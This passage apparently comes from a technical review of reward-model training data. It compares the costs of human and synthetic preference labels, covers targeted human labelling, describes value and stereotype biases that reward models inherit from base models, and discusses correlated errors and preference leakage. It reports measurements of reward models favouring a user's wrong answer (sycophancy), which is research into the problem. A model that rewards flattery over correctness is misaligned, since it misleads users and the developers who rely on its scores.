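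The table shows how the cost ratio for helpfulness changes with fewer votes. The specialist price of $10 a pair assumes pay of $100 an hour and six minutes per pair.

| Votes per pair | Cost of a synthetic pair (cents) | Human-to-synthetic cost ratio at $1.30 | Ratio at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.02 | 130 | 980 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 490 | 3,800 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1,700 | 13,000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2,800 | 22,000 |

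The roughly 29,500 helpfulness pairs that cost $300 in the experiment would cost about $14 with one vote per pair. Nobody has tested whether a policy trained with the noisier labels would be as good. A developer could also start with two or three votes per pair and pay for more only when those votes differ.

The price of human labels is much less certain. Banerjee and colleagues tried values from $1.00 to $1.60 and found that their conclusions held, but other estimates fall well outside that range. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, although some of its authors labelled pairs without pay. At $0.10, the ratio for helpfulness falls to about 10, and 10,000 human pairs cost $1,000 instead of $13,000.

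Hiring a data company can raise the cost of human labels in ways that a price per label leaves out. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers should expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. Lambert also advises collecting preferences on answers from the current family of models, so a developer may have to buy human labels again for a later model.

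### Results at equal budgets

Banerjee and colleagues first fine-tuned each base model on the chosen answers from its preference pairs, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. They scored each policy on 2,048 test prompts. For each prompt, another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the policy's answer with an answer that people had preferred in an existing dataset. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the policy won.

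Synthetic data gave the best results at every budget up to $1,000, the most the researchers spent on synthetic data alone. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars for helpfulness and the first $100 for summarization. The best human helpfulness data came from HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines. Even so, policies trained on up to $1,000 of it performed about the same as the untrained models. At $13,000, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

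The synthetic data's early lead comes largely from having more pairs. A budget of $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs. With two passes through each dataset in batches of 16, each training stage made only about ten updates on the human pairs, compared with more than 1,200 on the synthetic pairs. Ten updates are hardly enough to teach a base model to answer in the right format, regardless of where the labels came from.

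Human data did better than the same number of synthetic pairs on helpfulness. The 10,000 human pairs that cost $13,000 gave Llama and Qwen higher win rates than synthetic sets of up to about 98,000 pairs. This roughly agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on human labels predict human choices better than those trained on AI labels.

On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 72% with synthetic data but only 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarize somewhat before training, with a win rate of 41%, and small amounts of human data made it worse. Its win rate fell to 20% with 230 pairs, took about 6,000 pairs to recover, and reached 53% with 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset damages an existing skill, and that improving the skill takes more data.

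The age of the human data may explain much of this result. The human pairs and the test's reference answers both come from a 2020 dataset of summaries, mostly written by language models of that time. A policy that learned to imitate the preferred summaries perfectly would win only about half of its comparisons, and any further gain would have to come from DPO. The synthetic summaries came from a much newer model. The helpfulness results show a similar pattern. Anthropic's 2022 conversations were less useful for training than HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from the Anthropic dataset. Because the experiment compares whole datasets, it can't separate the value of a human label from the quality of the answers that come with it.

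### Why synthetic data levels off

Adding more synthetic data eventually stopped helping and sometimes made results worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues point out that every synthetic pair came from the same small writer model and the same judge, so additional pairs probably added less and less new information.

Part of the decline comes from answers that stop in the middle of a sentence. Their share of Olmo's answers rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as its win rate fell. Wherever a model's win rate changed by more than one point, this share moved in the opposite direction. The models may have learned to stop early from the synthetic data. In one sample conversation that the researchers print, the assistant says there are a few things to consider when lighting a film set, and its turn ends there. Better filtering of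 the data might therefore raise the highest achievable win rate without any human labels.

Bias in the labels offers a more general explanation. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives a rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, whereas synthetic preference data has little noise but more bias. In a simple model of this, the error after training on n pairs is

error = bias + noise / √n

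If each label is equally noisy, having 130 times as many pairs cuts the noise term by a factor of about 11, which gives synthetic data a large early lead. More pairs don't reduce the synthetic data's bias, so human data can overtake it once there are enough human pairs to bring their noise below that bias. On a fixed budget, this is more likely when human labels are cheaper or the judge is more biased.

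Reward models show the same levelling off on a much larger scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million existing pairs without human labels or further checks did not improve on a reward model trained on the original small set. The team also trained reward models on dozens of public preference datasets, both separately and combined. The combined data gave an average benchmark score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

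### What the budget experiment can show about reward models

Banerjee and colleagues trained policies with DPO and did not train reward models with a scalar head. In their experiment, much of the data's value came from teaching base models to write in the right format, which a reward model doesn't need to learn. A developer who already has a good chat model and only wants to score its answers might therefore gain less from thousands of cheap pairs. The budget at which human labels start to outperform AI labels could be quite different for a reward model.

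Using a model to score the policies also complicates the result. Two of the researchers checked the scoring model on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them in 72% and 76% of comparisons, and they agreed with each other in 80%. On summarization, it agreed with them in 78% and 66%, and they agreed with each other in 60%. The scoring model therefore agreed with each researcher about as often as they agreed with each other, but the samples are small. For summarization, the model that labelled the training pairs and the model that scored the policies had similar written criteria, including an instruction to give less weight to polished sentences. This may have favoured the policies trained on synthetic labels.

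The models that Banerjee and colleagues used for writing, labelling and training were all small by current standards. Stronger models for writing and judging might raise the ceiling for synthetic data, but higher prices per token would also raise the cost. The early advantage of cheap data would probably remain because the price gap is so large. The crossover at $13,000 is much less likely to apply elsewhere, especially since they tested no human budget between $1,000 and $13,000 on helpfulness.

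### Human preferences taken from Reddit votes

Policies trained on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), one of the human preference datasets for helpfulness, performed worse than the untrained model in all three model families. SHP treats one Reddit comment as better than another if it received a higher score despite being posted later.

Banerjee and colleagues tried to fix this by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, taking one pair per post, and requiring the higher-scoring comment to have more than twice the other's score. None of the models matched those trained on HelpSteer3. They suggest that votes also reflect humour, visibility and a forum's customs. They add that fine-tuning on forum comments teaches a policy to write like a forum user, which the scoring model doesn't reward.

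Reddit comments are poor examples of how a chatbot should write, but this should matter less for a reward model, which only scores answers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s comparison of public datasets, a reward model trained on data from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five averaged 64.7. Models trained on HelpSteer3 and its predecessor, HelpSteer2, averaged 68.2 and 63.6 respectively, and NVIDIA had paid annotators for HelpSteer2. Reddit votes may therefore be a usable source of preferences for scoring answers.

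### Splitting a budget between the two sources

Banerjee and colleagues tried to combine the cheap coverage of synthetic data with the higher quality of human data, spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs. The human share has to be that large because synthetic pairs are so cheap. With 90% of the money going to human pairs, a helpfulness mix still contains about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. At 99%, the counts are close, with 9,900 human pairs and about 12,700 synthetic ones.

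Averaged over two training runs, mixes of human and synthetic data almost always did worse than the better of the two sources, and some did worse than both. For Llama on summarization, every mix had a win rate between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic result. The researchers suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, and they recommend using only one source.

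One reason may be that the two halves of the mix led policies toward different styles. Policies trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average and those trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92, but those trained on the mix wrote only 37. More importantly, the human and synthetic pairs contained different prompts and answers, so the human labels didn't replace any of the AI judge's wrong labels, which all remained in the training data.

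### Choosing which pairs people label

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the pairs fixed and chose whether a human or GPT-4 should label each one. Their system, HyPER, uses MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs, each labelled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4. This let them build many versions of the dataset, with human labels for some pairs and GPT-4 labels for the rest, and train a reward model on each.

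HyPER then learns to predict which version will produce the best reward model. According to a blog post on the method, *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), the predictor is a quadratic regression. It takes the numbers of human-labelled pairs with particular features, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers, and predicts the resulting reward model's RewardBench score.

The quadratic part allows the best amount of human labelling to be between none and all. As an invented example, suppose the predicted gain from human labels on complex prompts is 0.6x − 0.05x² points, where x is the number of such labels in hundreds. Six hundred human labels would add 1.8 points, but twelve hundred would add nothing. Because a prediction takes far less time than training a reward model, HyPER can try many simulated mixes and select the one with the highest predicted score.

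The selected mixes improved RewardBench performance by 7% to 13% over only human or only AI labels. On MultiPref, a mix with human labels for about 37% of the pairs outperformed human labels for all of them. Miranda and colleagues also found gains with other preference datasets and base models.

At the prices in the budget experiment, labelling 37% of 10,000 pairs by hand would cost $4,810 and labelling the rest with AI would cost about $64, compared with $13,000 for labelling every pair by hand. The saving is useful but much smaller than the 130-fold saving from a fully synthetic dataset. These figures exclude the cost of building the predictor, which needed two kinds of labels for every pair and many training runs. A developer would save money mainly by applying an existing predictor to new data.

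Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need human labels and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for models. If so, a developer shouldn't simply send the hardest questions to crowdworkers. Specialists might still be worth paying for those questions, but MultiPref's labels came from crowdworkers, so they can't be used to test this.

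HyPER's large gains on RewardBench probably overstate its value, since it chooses the mix predicted to score highest on that benchmark. When Miranda and colleagues used the reward models for best-of-N on other tests, the mixes improved performance by only 2% to 3%. Even this smaller gain shows that some AI labels were better for training than the human labels they replaced.

### Sending human labels to likely errors

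Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, compared random and targeted human labels directly. GPT-4o first labelled two large datasets, Anthropic's chat conversations and the Reddit summaries. The method then finds likely errors by looking for labels that don't fit the general pattern:

1. A reward model trains on the AI labels and scores both answers in every pair. If it gives a low or negative gap in favour of the answer that GPT-4o chose, the label may be wrong.
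2. Where the reward model disagrees most strongly, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above that group, where errors are common but less certain.
3. The next reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs, usually repeated four times, and on AI-labelled pairs that fit the pattern well. It skips many of the doubtful pairs in between.
4. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model relabels the full dataset for training a policy.

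Human labels for 6% of the chat data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7%, the level of GPT-4o's labels, to 89.6%. Human labels for 7% of the summary data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then trained policies by DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the starting model. The table shows how often each policy won.

| Labels used for training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
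| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with 6% to 7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of targeted human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

This largely resolves the apparent conflict with the budget experiment. Six per cent of the 161,000 chat pairs is about 9,700 labels, close to the 10,000 human pairs that Banerjee and colleagues bought with $13,000. If GPT-4o is wrong on a quarter of the pairs, the full dataset contains about 40,000 errors. Spreading 9,700 human labels at random would correct roughly 2,400 of them, because most of the labels would go to pairs that GPT-4o had already labelled correctly. The quarter of the data that the method works on contains about 10,000 errors, so 9,700 well-placed labels could in principle correct nearly all of them. The reward model can then apply what it has learned to the rest of the data.

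Placing the human labels well wasn't enough by itself. Xu and colleagues also ran the method without repeating the human labels or removing doubtful AI labels. After five rounds on the chat data, this version reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 75.7% without any human labels and 87.7% with the full method. The uncorrected AI errors had apparently outweighed the human labels. Splitting a budget by dollars has the same weakness, since it doesn't remove doubtful AI labels or give extra weight to human ones. Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing small amounts of targeted human data next.

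The size of the improvement is less certain because nobody provided new labels for this experiment. For the "human" labels, Xu and colleagues took the labels in existing datasets, trained a reward model on them, and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, 25% in chat and 20% in summaries. They treated the result as correct. A policy trained on the altered chat labels did better than one trained on the originals (55.7% against 51.0%), so the changes probably removed more errors than they added. But the changes also made the labels easier for another reward model to predict. Real annotators would be less consistent, particularly on the difficult pairs that this method sends them.

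### Human-guided filtering of 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used targeted human labels on a much larger scale. It collected 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets and set out to find and correct the bad labels. More than 99% of the pairs contain model-written prompts or answers. The work had two stages, and people were involved only in the first.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models described each pair's type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Annotators then checked a small selection and gave the final labels, which the team called gold. They could use search engines and other language models, but could not leave the decision to a model. Each round then went as follows:

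1. A reward model trains on AI-labelled pairs, and the team tests it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, the system retrieves similar unchecked pairs, with more of them where the reward model did badly. It retrieves eight if the reward model was wrong. If the reward model was right with a predicted preference of p, it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs at 60% and one at 90%.
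3. Several language models label the retrieved pairs and combine their votes. Their prompt includes similar gold pairs as examples of how people decided.
4. The new labels join the training data for the next reward model.

The second stage involved no people. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the gold labels and used it alongside the best reward model from the first stage to check the remaining pairs. Language models judged a pair again, with gold examples in the prompt, only when the best reward model disagreed with the existing label. The filtering also kept pairs whose original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the best reward model or the language models. In total, 26 million pairs remained.

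People checked a sample of the filter's decisions and agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6.

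### What the human labels contributed

The most informative comparison repeats the eight rounds without human guidance, using only language models and a reward model to filter the data. The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset.

| Stage | No filtering | Filtering without people | Human-guided filtering | Human-guided filtering, plus reversed labels |
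|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| After round 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| After round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| After round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance raised the score by 4.8 points by the last round when the method only removed bad pairs. The gain was larger when the method also reversed labels, because reversal added 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. Detecting a suspicious pair is apparently easier for models than determining whether its label should be reversed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* didn't run the second stage without human guidance, so the effect of guidance on the full dataset is unknown.

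In the first round, unaided human judgment seems to have contributed little. The starting reward model scored 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score to 71.4. With descriptions of what a good answer should contain, the score reached 72.1, and with the full procedure, which included search engines and language models, it reached 74.2. Each version used a different set of pairs, and the choice of pairs alone could change scores by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgment may be due to chance.

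The methods' agreement with the gold labels shows the same pattern. People working without language models matched 81% of the objective labels and 76% of the subjective ones, compared with 75% and 63% for language models alone. Language models guided by human labels and similar gold examples matched 93% and 84%. This comparison somewhat favours the guided models, because their examples came from the same gold set, which people had produced with the help of language models. Still, people were most useful when they could check facts and when models could apply their decisions to similar cases.

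This combination also seems affordable for general data. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, the labels would have cost $8,000 to $80,000. The team found that about 290,000 carefully filtered pairs were already enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model.

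The team's example of a $50,000 budget leaves out part of the cost. It covers 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 guided AI labels at $0.05 each, and automatic filtering of several million more pairs at $0.01 each. The labels alone cost $50,000, and filtering just 2 million pairs would add $20,000. A developer could stay within the budget by buying fewer guided AI labels.

In a specialist field, human labels would make up most of the cost. At the assumed specialist price of $10 per label, the same 50,000 human labels would cost $500,000, as much as the smaller vendor contract that Lambert describes. A developer in medicine or law would therefore have to use far fewer human labels. Targeting should help most there, but none of these experiments tested how few specialist labels would be enough.

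## Studies of released reward models and the values they inherit

A reward model's behaviour depends more on its base model when it is trained on fewer preference labels. This helps when the base model supplies knowledge of mathematics or chemistry. But base models also differ on questions that have no right answer, and several groups have measured these differences in publicly downloadable reward models.

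### Scoring every token as an answer

Asking a chatbot about its values is an unreliable way to measure them, because it may refuse to answer or answer differently each time. A reward model gives any answer a numerical score, and scoring a one-token answer takes a single pass through the network. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) therefore asked ten released reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the reply, a method they call exhaustive token search. This meant scoring about 128,000 tokens for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Google's Gemma 2.

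One developer had trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "freedom". Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect this fault comes from the preference data, where such words appear unusually often in unsafe or rejected answers.

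Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between "love" and "freedom" more systematically in a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used a psychologists' list of words for agency (individual goals, as in "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "family"). Ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, ranked 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

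When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. Word familiarity alone would not explain this reversal, because a model that simply gave higher scores to familiar words would favour the same words in both cases. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data) of 0.40 to 0.43.

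Both groups of models had more communion words, such as "love", than agency words, such as "freedom", among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger in the Gemma-based models. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second word list, covering five kinds of moral concern, gave less clear results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, which suggests that they favor these words as answers whether or not the question is about something good.

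The ten models are also not fully independent. Two of the four Gemma-based models are versions of the same Skywork reward model, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* treats a third as a variant of that model with a different training loss. Comparing released models therefore can't fully separate the effect of the base model from the effects of the developers' other choices.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

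If the difference comes from the base models, it should already appear in their probabilities. Christian and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by how likely each model was to answer with them. Both the chat versions and the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, showed the same pattern as the reward models. The difference was therefore present before any of the reward models were trained on preference data.

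The researchers then compared the models across their whole shared vocabulary. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, log(q/p) is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, by the same reasoning that gives a DPO-trained model its implicit reward. The difficulty is that this ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

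MWLR = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Suppose a stray symbol has probability 10⁻¹² in the first model and 10⁻⁹ in the second, while a real answer has probability 0.05 in the first and 0.40 in the second. The unweighted log-ratio is 6.9 for the symbol and 2.1 for the answer. After weighting, the answer scores 0.47 and the symbol scores almost zero.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer the questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The MWLR between the original and the copy ranked all ten words highest. Between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked highest of the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark.

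"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, so using a larger base model doesn't seem to remove the difference. Some of that growth may only reflect larger models putting more probability on a single answer, since the measure gives more weight to likely tokens. All 21 comparisons also used the same question.

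These results are a particular concern for the endogenous reward, which scores answers by the base model's probabilities. A developer who uses it adds no preference data that could reduce the base model's leanings.

### How much preference data reduces the gap

The best evidence that the base model causes the difference comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical data and settings for both. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. They also ran the experiment on Qwen2.5 3B and compared their results with two reward models that Yang and colleagues released in 2024.

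| Base models | Preference pairs | Difference in agency and communion rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrowed in the first third or so of training, then stayed about the same |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Smaller with more data; about 100,000 pairs needed to mitigate it |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | Up to 106,000 | Did not close |
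| Llama and Gemma, regularized (Yang and colleagues) | More than 630,000 | Still large |

During the Skywork training, each model's scores moved towards the other's. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". But the scores stopped converging well before training ended, so training longer on the same data would probably not have closed the gap.

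Qwen's reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap with the others didn't narrow at all during the Skywork training. The figure of 100,000 pairs therefore applies only to one pair of base models and one kind of value.

The last row of the table isn't a controlled comparison. Yang and colleagues' method keeps the part of the network that predicts the next token, and it penalizes changes that damage the model's ability to write. The penalty is meant to help the reward model generalize, but it may also preserve the base model's leanings. Nobody has yet trained the same reward model with and without the penalty to test whether it does.

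Christian and colleagues may also have limited how much the models could change by using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might reduce the gap with less data.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found something similar in chat models. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, they applied a psychological model of polite speech, which estimates how a speaker weighs competing aims. The chat models' values shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or training method.

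These results imply that if a developer buys fewer human labels, the reward model will keep more of the base model's leanings. A set of 1,000 specialist labels is far smaller than the smallest set in this experiment. The remaining leanings may hardly matter for a reward model that checks proofs. They could matter in medicine, where one good answer might stress the patient's own choice and another the support of family. However, no one has tested whether preferences for single words carry over to such answers.

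AI labels could cheaply supply the missing preference data. At the prices in Banerjee and colleagues' budget experiment, 100,000 human pairs would cost $130,000 and the same number of synthetic pairs $1,000 to $2,000. But an LLM judge is also built on a base model and may have inherited leanings from it. Christian and colleagues varied the source and amount of data but did not compare human labels with AI labels, so their results don't show whether AI labels would replace a reward model's inherited leanings with people's preferences or with the judge's.

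### Leanings in merged models

None of these studies measured the values of a merged reward model, so the following points are inferences. The domain model's fine-tuning may have changed its values as well as its knowledge, so merging could add a second source of leanings. Averaging can't cancel the base model's leanings, because both models started from it. Averaging also weakens the changes made by preference training, so a leaning that this training had reduced could partly return.

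Merged text generators offer some evidence on which parent matters more. *BYOL* (2026) describes merging Google's Gemma 3 chat model with versions trained for Chichewa and Māori. The merged models' scores for social bias and toxicity closely matched those of the original chat model, while the unmerged language experts had the weakest safety results. The Chichewa expert had 60% of the weight in its merge, so the merged model's bias didn't simply follow the merge weights. Likewise, λ alone didn't show which parent would dominate in the merges by Choudhary and colleagues.

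Li and colleagues, who merged text reward models with a vision model, warn that merging doesn't in itself reduce existing biases. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes a way to try to reduce a bias with weight arithmetic, by fine-tuning a copy of the model to show the bias and then subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model. The drawback is having to train the biased copy first.

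Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove biases from a reward model's internal representations instead. They average the representations of answers with and without some feature, such as wordiness, and subtract the direction that separates the two averages. This reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty while lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point. It didn't work for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, because the same direction also carried useful information. It is unknown whether the method could remove a preference for agency or communion without losing useful information.

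Fein and colleagues' sycophancy results also show that a reward model's behavior depends on more than its base model. They told each reward model that the user believed a wrong answer, using only questions that the reward model otherwise got right. Two reward models from the same Skywork series favored the user's wrong answer 24% of the time when built on Qwen3 8B and 31% when built on Llama 3.1 8B. A reward model from the Allen Institute, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, did so 58% of the time. Here the developer's data and training made a much larger difference than the base model.

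### From single words to whole answers

Most of the evidence for inherited values comes from one-word answers, which people rarely want from a chatbot. In their first study, Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but those answers were artificial strings too. A study of dialect gives a reason for caution.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested ten reward models on words found only in standard American English or only in other dialects, such as African American English. The words from other dialects scored higher on average as one-word answers. Elle then gave the models reasoning problems in standard and African American English, with the same correct answer for both versions of a problem. Scores were slightly higher for the standard version of algorithm problems and for the African American English version of logic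 and planning problems. Scores for isolated words therefore didn't predict how the models scored the same dialect in context.

Dialect bias differed between reward models built on different versions of the same base model. Among the Allen Institute's reward models, the one built on the pretrained version of Llama 8B favoured standard English by 0.41 points, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured African American English by 0.19 points. This is evidence that reward models don't inherit every bias unchanged from pretraining.

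The test with whole problems compares scores for two different prompts, but only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect which answer a reward model ranks highest. To find a bias that would affect best-of-N, a researcher would have to keep the prompt fixed and vary the dialect of the answer.

The effect of prompt language may be more clearly linked to pretraining. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that a Qwen-based reward model scored answers most consistently across languages when the prompt was in Chinese, while reward models built on Llama and Gemma were most consistent when it was in English. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the main language of each base model's pretraining text, but they didn't test this.

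### Audits of stereotypes and opinions

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, audited 27 models using whole sentences. One of their tests, StereoSet, pairs a short context with two continuations, one fitting a stereotype and one contradicting it. Of the 16 models trained specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 significantly favoured occupational stereotypes. None significantly favoured the opposite in either category. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured its opposite.

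An average over all categories can hide this. The table converts the published log-odds for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model into percentages.

| Category | Pairs | Share in which the continuation against the stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Occupation | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores avoided stereotypes about race and religion more often, but the relationship disappeared when they compared only models from the same base-model family. They conclude that a model's family is a better predictor of whether it avoids stereotypes than its benchmark score. This result fits the experiments on agency and communion, but it is weaker evidence because reward models in the same family often share preference data too.

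The DPO-trained models in the audit were close to neutral on gender and occupation. Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored them by their implicit rewards, which divide out the starting model's probabilities. That division may remove some of the starting model's stereotypes, which would be an advantage over a scalar head. Alternatively, implicit rewards may be less sensitive to this kind of difference.

Results for a single model depend heavily on the test, and also on the wording of the prompt. ArmoRM, another 8-billion-parameter reward model, treated "he" and "she" almost equally in sentences about occupations, yet had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet among the five models the researchers studied closely. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes so strongly that it scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt explicitly asked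 for a continuation, that share fell to about 13%, and the model no longer avoided stereotypes overall.

Political and social opinions are harder to audit because there is no correct answer to compare them with. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) converted the scores of seven older reward models into percentages and compared them with US survey answers from 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting for a particular group's view didn't overcome these biases.

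Part of this agreement may come from the method. A reward model whose scores barely differ gives every answer a nearly equal percentage, which most closely matches groups whose opinions are evenly divided. Even without that problem, the comparison could only show whose opinions the scores resemble. The same limit applies to comparing how models rank "freedom" and "love". Two reward models trained on the same preferences should rank the words alike, so a gap between them is a sign of the base model's influence, but nobody knows which ranking is closer to what people want.

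### Shared ancestry and shared errors

Checking a reward model's scores against those of other models works less well for catching its biases if the models have the same origins. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. In its comparison of 31 open reward models, raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 didn't reliably improve results on seven newer benchmarks.

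Two reward models built on the same base start with the same internal representations. If the base model represents a confident true answer and a confident false one almost identically, both scalar heads will be poor at separating them, and both reward models may make the same mistake. Training on the same preference data can also cause shared mistakes, because both models learn from the same wrong labels.

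Suppose three reward models each judge 80% of pairs correctly and a developer takes the majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three always fail on the same pairs, the majority is right 80% of the time, so the second and third models do not improve accuracy. If half of each model's errors are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time.

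*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors among 349 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. The study tested models on answering questions, so the figures may differ for reward models.

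The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and two unrelated models could both choose them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

Choosing reward models from different families helps, but their errors may still be correlated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting developers or model families can overstate how much the models differ. A developer with a few hundred reliably labelled pairs could directly measure how often two reward models get the same pairs wrong.

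## Experiments on related models as writer, labeller and evaluator

Reward models with the same ancestry can share errors, and so can the models used throughout a synthetic-data project. One model writes the answers, another labels them, and a third evaluates the model trained on them. If all three come from one family, they can reward a shared quirk as if it were quality. Suppose models in the family tend to open every answer with a short summary. The writer produces such answers, the labeller rates them higher, the trained model learns to write them, and the evaluator gives it a high score, all without anyone asking a person whether the summaries help.

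### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much evaluation scores are inflated when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. They describe three such relationships. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (by being fine-tuned from it or trained on its outputs), or both can belong to one family, such as two versions of GPT.

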